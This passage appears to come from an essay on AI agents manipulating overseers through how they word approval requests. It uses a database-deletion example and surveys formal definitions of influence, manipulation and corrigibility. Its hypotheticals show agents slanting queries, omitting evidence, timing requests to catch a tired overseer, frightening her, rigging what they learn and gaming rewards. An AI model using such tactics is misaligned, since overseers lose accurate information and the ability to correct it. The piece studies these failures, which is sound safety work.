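| Average of the five queries | 60% | 10 points away from deletion |

Without being asked, an overseer would usually leave things as they are, since agents mostly ask about things she hasn't thought about. Every approval would then count as distorted, and a refusal never would, even if the agent had frightened her into it. The comparison is also vague, because she might have found the column herself next month, with or without the access log open.

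With the standard form, the form's author chooses the wording instead of the agent. This helps if the author has no stake in the deletion, but the form could be slanted.

The average depends on which queries count as distinct. "Remove" and "drop" mean the same thing here, and if they count as one query with an approval rate of 92.5%, the average falls from 60% to 52%. The average also gives misleading queries as much weight as clear ones.

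### Penalising any change from doing nothing

Most formal definitions compare the person with how she would have been if the agent had done nothing. Let π be the agent's policy and π₀ a policy of always doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues hold that the agent influences a person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

where θ*t* is the person's state of mind at time *t*, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.

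A proposal from 2024 for measuring corrigibility turns a similar comparison into a penalty. It gives each policy the score

empowerment(π) × sim(P(*V* | π), P(*V* | π₀)).

Empowerment is how much the policy increases the overseer's ability to get what she values through her own actions. *V* stands for her values, and sim measures how similar two probability distributions are, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). One suitable choice for sim is e^(−*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

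Suppose that if the agent did nothing, there would be a 70% chance that the engineer cared more about keeping old records than about a tidy database. Under the agent's policy the chance is 40%. Then

*D* = 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.19,

and sim is e^(−0.19), or about 0.83. The change in her values costs the agent 17% of its score. Because the two parts of the score multiply, the agent would still accept this cost if the same policy raised her empowerment by more than 21%.

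This penalty covers only changes to the overseer's values, but queries often influence answers by changing her beliefs. An engineer who approves the deletion because she has heard only about the code search still has the values she started with. Carroll and colleagues' definition does cover her beliefs, but it also applies to any query that tells her anything.

They show how restrictive this can be. One rule they examine lets a system satisfy people's current preferences only if their minds develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, this rule allows the system only to do nothing. An agent under the same rule could hardly ask its overseer a question, since reading the question would already change what the overseer believed.

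A looser rule permits influence if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. In one example, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now never wants to see conspiracy material, but he would always want to see it after the change. Because these preferences conflict, the recommender again has to do nothing.

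### Letting people change naturally

People also change their minds without AI, and a baseline can allow for this. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for "natural" shifts in preference. Their ideal was a user who could access all the content and take it all in. No such user exists, so their baseline was people's preferences after interacting with a recommender that picked items at random.

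They tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences its users ended up with, but −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. When the researchers added penalties for departing from users' natural and initial preferences, the first score fell to 5.28 and the second rose to 4.57. They acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalties will also apply to some harmless changes.

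For a query, the ideal and its substitute can give very different answers. The ideal engineer would have read and understood the whole access log, while the random version would see a random selection of lines. If 10 of the log's 5,000 lines were suspicious, a random 20 would include a suspicious one only 4% of the time, so the ideal engineer might refuse the deletion while the random one approved it. The ideal has also become a different kind of standard, because it now describes an overseer who knows more rather than one the agent has left alone.

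A natural baseline doesn't always prevent harmful influence either. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing to pursue it. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Left alone, he would keep his ambition, so an assistant that served his natural preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

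### Giving the agent no credit for changing the answer

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) allow the person to change but stop the agent from benefiting from the change. They call a part of the world delicate, such as people's preferences, if it is hard to specify what we want from it and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. The agent values each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action, but counts the action's other effects as usual.

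In the paper's illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long one 1, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person will stay put whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person happens to fall in, it takes the short path.

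To apply this to asking, treat the engineer's answer as the delicate part. If *q*₀ is a default query, the agent gives any other query *q* the score

Σ P(*a* | *q*₀) × *U*(*q*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*, and *U*(*q*, *a*) is the agent's payoff if it sends *q* and gets *a*. Take the earlier payoffs of 10 for finishing after a plain query, 9 for finishing after a slanted one and 2 for standing down, with approval rates of 50% and 90%. Suppose a third query warns that there is no backup. Checking this lowers the payoff for finishing to 9.9, and the warning cuts the chance of approval to 10%.

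| Query | Ordinary expected score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Slanted | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| With the warning | 2.8 | 5.95 |

The path-specific agent no longer has a reason to slant its query, but it still prefers not to check for a backup. It gets no credit for any change in the answer, even when the answer changes because the engineer learned something important. Designers who want the agent to warn the engineer have to reward warnings separately.

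Designers also have to choose the default for the comparison. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that people trust, using a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or keeping that part fixed at its present state. For the engineer, the default might be her answer to a standard form, her usual approval rate, or her last known opinion, respectively.

Removing the incentive doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In a simulation of content recommendation, all three defaults slowed the drift in users' preferences, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent with no wish to win approval might write "remove an unreferenced column" because the phrase is short, and that wording might still win approval.

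Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a related calculation to make an agent accept corrections. The agent scores each action by what it would achieve if it could freely ignore any correction, and gets a small bonus for accepting corrections. Since it never counts a correction as a loss, it has no reason to give anything up to avoid one. Hudson proves that the agent otherwise behaves as it would have under its original goal, and performs just as well until a correction arrives. In a small grid world, agents trained this way usually disabled an improper shutdown signal and left the proper one working, which agents trained by the other methods almost never did.

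If the engineer's "no" counts as a correction and the bonus is 0.1, the plain query scores 10.1 and the slanted one 9.1. The slanted query scores lower only because it takes more effort. If both wordings took the same effort, both would score 10.1 and the agent would have no preference between them. Hudson warns that the method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing corrections when doing so takes no extra effort, so developers should make the signal hard to disrupt. That would be difficult with wording, because "remove" is no harder to write than "delete". The method also adds no incentive to keep people informed, so that incentive has to come from the agent's original goal.

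### Scoring only what nobody reads

Another approach uses cases in which the agent's words could not have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions but could still manipulate people through its answers. To prevent this, a mechanism occasionally hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and automatically rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by being persuasive.

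The oracle learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained such an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when people read the oracle's prediction of 6, which was correct for the unread case. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read.

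The design requires that when an answer is hidden, nobody puts the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, where only the copy with the unread answer affects the oracle's reward. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers go unread only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so users never have to give up a real answer.

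*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises the basic objection that once someone reads the answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false. If people's reactions affect the outcome, the oracle has described a world that differs from the actual one. The alternative is to ask for a prediction that remains correct after people have read it. For the company above, that prediction is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But there may be several such predictions. If an engineer always does what she is forecast to do, "she will approve" and "she will refuse" would each be correct, so whoever chooses the forecast determines her decision.

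If nobody reads an agent's query, there is no answer to score. But many queries contain forecasts, such as "deleting this column won't break anything". A company could hold back a random 1% of queries, delete the column in a copy of the database, and reward the agent according to whether anything broke. This would encourage honest forecasts, but it would give no guidance on which forecasts to include or how to word them.

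The Scientist AI, a design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is meant to have no goals. It estimates the probability of a statement under given conditions, which may be counterfactual. Each question has a single correct probability under the system's model of the world, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect, although real training only approximates this.

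*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds two requirements. The predictor must be able to predict what would happen if it announced a particular forecast, and the effects of its deployed forecasts must not influence its training. It could then predict that a forecast would sway people without having learned to favor that forecast.

Even when each question has a single correct probability, someone still has to choose which question to ask. For the discount column, the risk is 2% given the code search alone and 17% given both the search and the access log. Both figures are correct, but they lead the engineer to opposite decisions. If the agent chooses the conditions, it can choose the answer even when the predictor is honest.

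### Choosing which question to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines the choice of question. It studies agents that learn what to want while already acting on it. Its main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The child chooses which parent to ask, and being a banker brings rewards more easily.

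The database agent is in the same position if a "yes" gives it the goal of deleting the column and a "no" gives it the goal of keeping it. Suppose it can ask either "Remove an unreferenced column?" or "Permanently delete discount records?", but not both. Whether it can rig the result depends on what it believes about the engineer:

| What the agent believes about her answers | Chance of "yes" to "remove" | Chance of "yes" to "delete" | Learning process |
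|---|---|---|---|
| The same to both wordings, equally likely to be "yes" or "no" | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Certainly "yes" to "remove" and "no" to "delete" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out a fact that the world has already settled. Let *R* be a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and let μ be a possible world. After any complete history *h*, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

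P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but they have no effect on which *R* is correct in each world.

An unriggable process meets a weaker condition. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the possible reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(*h* | π) × *e*(*h*)

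is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point the agent might reach. The agent can't push the result in one direction on average.

The middle row of the table shows how the two conditions differ. An engineer who says "yes" when the agent asks about "removing" the column might have said "no" to "deleting" it. For the process to be uninfluenceable, the correct goal for this engineer would have to be deletion if the agent asked about "removing", but keeping the column if it asked about "deleting". No fact about her settles which goal is right, so the agent's choice of question helps to determine its goal.

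Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid to show what can go wrong:

- When the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked over to ask the mother, even though it already knew her answer. It scored 9.5, while going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.
- When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking either of them. It stayed officially undecided and took the money, which was worth 4.9 by its own reckoning and −0.1 by the parents' answer.
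- When all four combinations were equally likely, it asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2, but if the mother's answer was the correct one, it really earned 2.45.

Their remedy is to define the correct goal as the one the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what people would have written. On the grid, the default policy was to ask the mother. This works because the designers have already decided whose answer counts.

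### Why a fixed average is not enough

An agent can't change the average of what it learns from an unriggable process, but the process can still produce a bad result every time. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses every game.

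Keeping the overseer's average belief fixed does not protect the overseer's decision either. The agent that designed its own test doubled its approvals without changing the engineer's average belief. It did so by making her belief reach the approval threshold more often.

Unriggability is also easily lost. In the middle row of the table, the agent can't favour deletion because it doesn't know how the engineer reacts to each wording. If it could first read through her past approvals, it might discover that she says "yes" to "remove" and "no" to "delete", and it could then rig the result. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so overseers who want the option of changing their minds can't also expect an unriggable agent.

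### When the change is welcome

The main objection to all these baselines is that true and welcome information also moves answers away from them. Suppose the engineer would approve the deletion 40% of the time on the standard form. If the agent adds that there is no backup, approval falls to 5%, a change of 35 points. If it omits this and calls the data "unreferenced", approval rises to 50%, a change of 10 points. Measured by distance from the baseline, the helpful query distorts the answer more than three times as much as the slanted one.

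A better formula for distance wouldn't fix this. Carroll and colleagues found that they could make objectionable influence seem desirable by keeping the mathematics of an example the same and telling a different story about it. The story of Bob and the conspiracy theories has the same structure as one in which a person learns to value something worthwhile, so no one could tell the two apart from the numbers alone.

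The 2024 proposal to penalize changes in values has this problem, as its author concedes. Under that penalty, an agent would avoid helping people improve their values in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by discussing the history of philosophy with them. It also couldn't protect its overseers from manipulation by others, because their values would then differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. It might even have to manipulate them itself. If people would have replaced an idle agent with another AI that changed their values, the penalty would give the agent a reason to cause the same change.

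One proposed reply is to compare over a much shorter time. Suppose that each minute the agent has a tiny chance of freezing for that minute. The baseline is then what the overseer would value now if the agent froze, which is close to what she already values. The agent could protect her from somebody else's propaganda if she asked, because the comparison would no longer include the years of propaganda she would otherwise have seen.

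This answers the objection about outside manipulation, but it doesn't help much with queries. If an engineer's agent freezes for a minute, it doesn't tell her that there is no backup. So if the baseline includes her beliefs, the warning still counts as a departure from it.

The shorter comparison also penalizes gradual influence much less than sudden influence. Suppose an agent wants to raise the chance that the engineer prefers a tidy database from 50% to 90%. Doing this in one step would lower its score by 31% under the similarity measure used earlier. If the agent moved her one percentage point at a time, and each step were measured from the values she held just before it, no step would lower the score by more than about 0.05%, and all forty together would lower it by about 1%.

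## Comparing the answer with what a better-informed overseer would endorse

An engineer who refuses a deletion because the agent warned her that there was no backup will probably be glad of the warning. If she approves it because the agent called the data "unreferenced", she may regret her answer once she has read the access log. Comparing each answer with what she would say if she knew more might show which change she would welcome. Comparing it with what she would have said without the agent's comment doesn't, because the agent changed her answer in both cases.

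Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. He calls it deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

### Semi-ideal conditions

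A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty. Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. A company applying the definition to its own agents would have to add its private records, such as the access log.

Suppose the engineer starts with a 10% estimate that the discount column is in use and would put it at 17% after reading everything, a gap of 7 points. If the agent reports only the empty code search, her estimate falls to 2%, which is 15 points from the informed figure. If it reports only the access log, her estimate rises to 50%, which is 33 points away. Each report is true but deceptive by this definition, while reporting the two together is not deceptive.

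Tarsney's adviser is much more ordinary than the all-knowing, perfectly rational adviser philosophers often imagine. She has seen only the information that exists, has limited time, and may deliberate badly or draw the wrong conclusion. Tarsney doesn't idealize her further because nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of someone would choose, so somebody else would have to decide. An agent that followed the perfectly rational standard might conceal evidence of a vaccine's side effects to protect the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. Tarsney wants AI systems to avoid this kind of paternalism. His semi-ideal conditions are modest enough that researchers could put people in them, at least roughly, and see what they say.

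The drawback of this modesty is that if the engineer would misread the log even after two days of study, her mistaken answer becomes the standard. An agent that talked her out of the mistake would then count as manipulating her, unless its explanation was part of what she would have read.

When the informed engineer endorses an answer, she is judging what her actual self should do in her actual situation. She may know that nothing uses the column, and would delete it herself, but she might still advise her actual self, who doesn't know this, to wait until somebody has checked.

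### Measuring the three answers

Tarsney would test whether an AI system misleads people by comparing what they believe or choose before seeing its output, what they believe or choose afterwards, and what they endorse after long, informed study. Suppose a company tries this with the discount column, using similar groups of engineers (all figures are invented). After two days with the code, the logs and the billing team's notes, 10% of the engineers endorse deleting the column.

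| Query | Engineers who approve | Distance from the informed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 40% | 30 points |
| Form plus "there is no backup" | 5% | 5 points |
| Form that calls the data "unreferenced" | 50% | 40 points |

The warning looked like a larger distortion than the slanted wording when both were compared with the standard form. But the warning brings the engineers closer to the informed answer and the slanted wording takes them further from it, which is the result a definition of manipulation should give.

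Group percentages can hide errors that cancel out, though. If a query persuaded ten engineers to approve against their informed judgement and ten others to refuse against theirs, the approval rate would not change. Tarsney's definition concerns each person's own answers, so the company would need all three answers from the same engineer, who might stick to her first one just to be consistent.

The definition also depends on what the overseer would have chosen without the query, so it has the same problem as the previous baselines. Tarsney suggests that a statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that she would, when better informed, consider worse than the one she would have chosen had the speaker not intervened. Without a query, the engineer would have left the column alone. If she would endorse keeping it when better informed, even the standard form is manipulative,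 because it gets approval for the deletion 40% of the time. If she would endorse deleting it, no query about the deletion can be manipulative, since the worst outcome is that the column stays where it was.

Tarsney concedes that large-scale testing is unrealistic, because evaluating one model would take thousands of hours of human work and developers can easily produce many variants of it. He proposes using such studies to train other AI systems, which would add missing context to what a model tells people. He also considers a less demanding safeguard suggested by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which users ask a truthful AI system whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. An engineer could put this question to her agent before approving anything. But unwary users may not think to ask, and a capable system could discourage them from asking by winning trust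 it doesn't deserve.

### Records also come in some order

Even when an overseer is shown all the available information, someone has to put it in order, and that order can influence the overseer's judgment. If the access log is too long to read and the agent summarises it, the agent helps set the standard by which the company judges the agent's queries.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found that the order in which cases are presented can affect the judgments even of people who think about such problems professionally. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged whether it was right to save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, or by pushing a hiker in front of it.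 The two actions were rated as morally equal by 24% of participants when the diversion came first and by 45% when the push came first. Order affected the philosophers no less than the others.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave participants versions of the disease problem. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when told how many people would "die", and 32% when told how many would "be saved". Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on framing were no less susceptible. But even those told to reflect typically spent little more than a minute on the first problem, so the experiment does not show what would happen after two days of study.

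Suppose such differences do persist even when engineers read every document and take as long as they need. Of those who start with the company's promise to delete old customer data, 70% end up endorsing the deletion, compared with 30% of those who start with the unexplained reads in the access log. A query that raises approval from 50% to 60% then moves engineers towards the first group's answer and away from the second's, so whether the query is manipulative depends on the order of the files.

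The company could instead call a query manipulative only if it moves people away from both answers. But then, if approval started at 50%, an agent could shift it anywhere between 10% and 90% without breaking the rule.

### Reaching an endorsed answer without deliberation

Tarsney judges a statement by where it leads people and not by how it gets them there. Suppose the engineer would endorse the deletion after full study, but on a Monday morning she approves only half the time. The agent asks at ten to five on Friday, when she approves almost everything. This moves her towards the answer she would endorse, so it is not manipulative. Nor is it deceptive, because the hour has no effect on what she believes about the column. (A lie would be a different matter. If the agent falsely claimed that a disk was about to fail, it would be deceiving her about the disk even if the deletion was a good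 idea.)

Other definitions are based on the process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that compromises a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest, rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

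Tarsney objects to process tests because a system can bypass deliberation harmlessly. It might be so trustworthy that people believe it without deliberating, or it might appeal to an intuition that leads them to a wise choice. His definition also leaves out the agent's intentions. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such definitions include comparatively simple and less dangerous behaviour as a result.

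Tarsney's objection is persuasive for ordinary advice but less so for requests for approval. Suppose the agent proposes 100 deletions, 90 of which the engineer would endorse after full study, and gets them all approved late on Fridays. By Tarsney's definition, the agent manipulated her only in the other ten cases. But she didn't check any of the 100, and the company requires her approval because it doesn't know in advance which deletions are bad.

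The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a test that would catch this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). The test counts it against a method of persuasion if the method would have worked whatever it was promoting. A company could check by occasionally inserting a harmless dummy request that no informed engineer would approve, and seeing whether it also gets approved on a Friday. Carlsmith doubts that the test is complete. It would count against the way people become attached to whichever home town they grow up in, though few would call that brainwashing. It may also miss messages that work only because of what they contain, such as an imaginary novel that turns altruists into egoists without any falsehood or error of logic.

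### Vigilance

Carey and Everitt use a standard that depends on the information the human already has. They call a human vigilant if she asks the agent to shut down whenever, given that information, letting it continue has a worse expected result than stopping it:

E(*U* | *i*) < E(*U*₀ | *i*) ⟹ *H* = 0.

*U* measures how good the outcome is for the human, *U*₀ measures how good it would be for her if the agent shut down, and *i* is her information. *H* = 0 means that she requests a shutdown. A vigilant human may also request an unnecessary shutdown.

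The same condition applies to a deletion if we treat refusing it as a small shutdown. A correct deletion saves an hour and a wrong one loses 30, so the engineer should refuse whenever the risk is above 1 in 31, or about 3%. If the agent only ever reports an empty code search, the risk is about 2%, so she can approve deleting all 92 such columns in the earlier example and still be vigilant. Two of them are in use, so the net saving is 90 − 60 = 30 hours. If the agent always reported the access log as well, she would refuse to delete the 6 columns with unexplained reads, one of which is in use, and save 85 − 30 = 55 hours. She is vigilant in both cases, but she saves 25 fewer hours when the agent leaves out the log.

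The expected values also depend on how the agent behaves. Suppose it mentions the log only when the log is clean. A message that reports only the code search now means there were unexplained reads, so the risk is 17% and a vigilant engineer would refuse. If she takes the message at face value and approves, she isn't vigilant, even though she was right to approve when she received the same message before.

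Vigilance is one part of what Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructability, their version of corrigibility. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, meaning that it would certainly shut down if the human requested it: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. Here *S* = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has created have shut down, and "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, whatever the human would otherwise have said.
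- It ensures that the human is vigilant, with probability 1.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral outcome, on average: E(*U*₀) ≥ 0.

Such an agent provably has an expected value of at least zero for the human. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks it to stop and it stops. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore no worse on average than if the agent always stopped, and caution guarantees that always stopping is worth at least zero.

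An agent that isn't cautious could make itself indispensable. An engineer would still be vigilant even if they approved the deletion only because the agent had already rewritten the reports to depend on it.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition does not exclude all manipulation. A shutdown instructable agent could change the human's mood, her preferences or her instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to compensate. It might cure cancer and also manipulate her into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate her into being vigilant. For example, the database agent might invent stories of ruined companies until the engineer was too frightened to approve anything risky. She would then refuse every deletion she ought to refuse, but because the agent had deceived her.

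### Armstrong's dilemma

Both accounts judge a query at least partly by its results, so both need some standard for a good result. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong argues that such a standard is hard to avoid. Designers could give an agent a list of forbidden methods, such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, and it could plausibly learn to avoid them from examples. But an agent that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour-long conversation wouldn't need any of those methods.

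The agent can also mislead unintentionally. One reply to the essay describes a hypothetical AI system that openly offers to explain the arguments for and against some value and answers every question honestly. If the system gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and presents them very clearly, it may convince the user of something false without the user noticing anything wrong.

The alternative is to compare what the person ends up believing or doing with what she ideally should have believed or done. Armstrong argues that the agent would then have to do almost all the work of discovering what she should value, and that if it can do that, it might as well pursue those values directly. Carey and Everitt accept a similar point about their own definition, in which vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could build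 an agent to maximise it, and the human's instructions would be much less useful.

There may be options besides these two. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that one could instead look at what the agent is trying to achieve and whether the user would want it to try. Even if outcomes are the only test, the dilemma is less severe for a single request than for an agent that shapes someone's values over many years.

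An agent may know which facts matter to a decision without knowing what the decision should be. Armstrong concedes that an agent could learn that a person should value "what's hidden in this safe" without knowing what the safe contains. The database agent might know that the engineer would keep the column if the billing system used it and delete it otherwise. It then has good reason to tell her about the access log, but it still needs her to find out from the billing team who has been reading the data.

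Rough limits can also be useful. Armstrong mentions that an agent could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes. If past studies suggest that between 5% and 30% of informed engineers would endorse deletions like this one, a wording that gets 50% approval is suspect, even if the exact figure is unknown. The company can do these studies itself. Studying fifty past requests for two working days each would take about 800 hours. The company could then use the results to reject misleading templates without the agent learning the right answer to a new request. The results would be less informative about unusual requests, where an engineer's judgement is most needed.

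An agent that can predict the informed answer fairly well may still need to ask. In the earlier calculation, asking a ten-minute question was better than making an irreversible deletion, even at 95% confidence.

For agents that must ensure vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest several methods that don't require full knowledge of human values. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, agents could learn to describe its consequences in detail, and researchers could look for lies using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with certainty. Armstrong likewise thinks weaker forms of corrigibility could serve as "training wheels" while people work out what they want AI systems to value.

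### Whether there is a settled informed answer

It is hard to find out what a better-informed overseer would endorse, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always a definite answer. He is criticising the theory that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value. People's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits of thought, rather than fixed and written down somewhere in their minds, so idealising someone, for example by giving her more information, can change what she cares about.

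Some of Carlsmith's examples involve far more extreme idealisation than Tarsney's. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate flowing machines and can't explain why. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has gone badly wrong. Tarsney's modest conditions have an advantage here, because an engineer who spends two days with an access log will not become so alien.

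Other doubts apply to ordinary people too. Carlsmith suspects that someone who read the same books or had the same experiences in a different order could end up with very different values. Asking whether the person approves of the process afterwards doesn't identify the right one, because successful brainwashing would also pass that test. The egoist novel is a particular problem for Tarsney because it is publicly available, so it might well be among the things a person should see before deciding how much to give to charity. Reading it will probably lead her to endorse giving less, but anyone who leaves it out to protect her has chosen her values for her.

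Carlsmith considers two responses to this problem. Different ways of idealising a person may mostly reach the same conclusions. If they don't, they may still agree on a great deal, since hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks. For the database agent, this partial agreement may usually be enough. An engineer who deletes a column because she doesn't know that the billing system needs it is mistaken about how to achieve her own goals, and Carlsmith regards such mistakes as the easy case. The standard is least reliable when everybody knows the facts and the engineer has to weigh, say, customers' privacy against the value of old records.

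He concludes that idealised selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities, and that it is up to the actual person which of them to trust. Applied to queries, this would let the engineer decide whether to judge what the agent sends her by two days of study, a colleague's review or her own first impression.

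## Influence the overseer has agreed to

If an engineer can decide how much study an answer needs, she can also decide which influences she will accept. She might welcome a blunt warning that there is no backup, but object if the agent saves its requests for Friday afternoons because she approves more of them when she is tired. On this view, an influence is acceptable if the overseer would approve of it if told about it.

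Suppose the database agent tells the engineer how it plans to ask. If it plans to start with the missing backup because it expects this to make her refuse, she should be happy with that, even though the agent is choosing its words for their effect. If it plans to call the data "unreferenced" because she usually says yes to requests that use that word, she should object. She would probably also object to the Friday plan, even if she would endorse the deletion under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. She could also agree to openly one-sided influence, for instance by telling the agent to argue as hard as it can against every deletion.

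### Asking the agent what it is trying to achieve

Christiano proposed a version of this test in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*. Armstrong worried about an agent that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant conversation, but Christiano replied that it doesn't matter whether the conversation is pleasant. He said that if someone asked whether he wanted his AI system to try to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no.

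To find out whether the system was trying to influence him, the overseer would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it answered that it wanted him to believe some claim, he would tell it that he didn't endorse this and that it should be careful about influencing him in that way. The system would then change its behaviour.

Christiano thinks this makes corrigibility a "basin of attraction". In mathematics, this is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same state, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. An agent may begin with a slightly wrong idea of what influence its overseer accepts, but she can find and fix the mistake as long as the agent answers honestly and follows corrections. To keep steering her, the agent would have to lie or ignore a direct instruction, and either would be a much more serious failure than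 the original mistake.

A lie would also be hard to keep up. Christiano expects he would probably notice an inconsistency if he asked several related questions, unless the agent had built an elaborate web of lies. With enough questions, he should therefore be able to tell whether the agent is corrigible or is working hard to deceive him, with few unclear cases in between. He suggests that this test could define corrigibility even if people seldom ran it.

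Armstrong thought this was better than other versions of corrigibility he had seen, but pointed out that it is easy to mislead people with truthful answers. A valet who had put the flattering photographs on top could say that he was trying to help the billionaire write his will as well as possible, and it "wouldn't even be a lie". The database agent could say that it was trying to get a decision about the column. The engineer would learn more by asking whether it had expected the words "permanently delete" to get a different answer.

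Even a completely honest agent may have no intention of influencing the answer. If training on approval has taught it to write "remove an unreferenced column", its only aim may be to write a clear request. By questioning the agent, the engineer can correct only aims that it has and can report.

### Honest persuasion towards a mistake

The computer engineer Wei Dai made a different objection, that a system open about its purpose could still have skewed moral judgement and so honestly persuade its user of something false. Dai added that the same could happen with a factual belief or a plan of action.

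Suppose the database agent overestimates the legal risk of keeping old customer data. It offers to go through the arguments with the engineer, who agrees and ends up convinced that the company should delete almost everything. If she asks why it offered, it can truthfully say that it wanted to help her decide. She has agreed to the influence and has no reason to correct it.

Christiano accepts that this can happen. People who must answer a moral question quickly may get it wrong, whether they think alone or with help. He wants an AI system that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, not one that removes the possibility of moral error. Such a system could also understand the danger and be careful about irreversible commitments. For the discount column, this might mean archiving the data first.

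Dai replied that he wanted a system at least as competent in moral philosophy as in science or persuasion, not one that never makes moral mistakes. The comparison matters because an agent's persuasive ability could improve faster than its judgement. Christiano himself worries that AI may be relatively better at tasks with rapid feedback. An agent finds out within minutes whether the engineer approved a deletion, but may not find out for months whether the deletion was wise.

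### Whose approval counts

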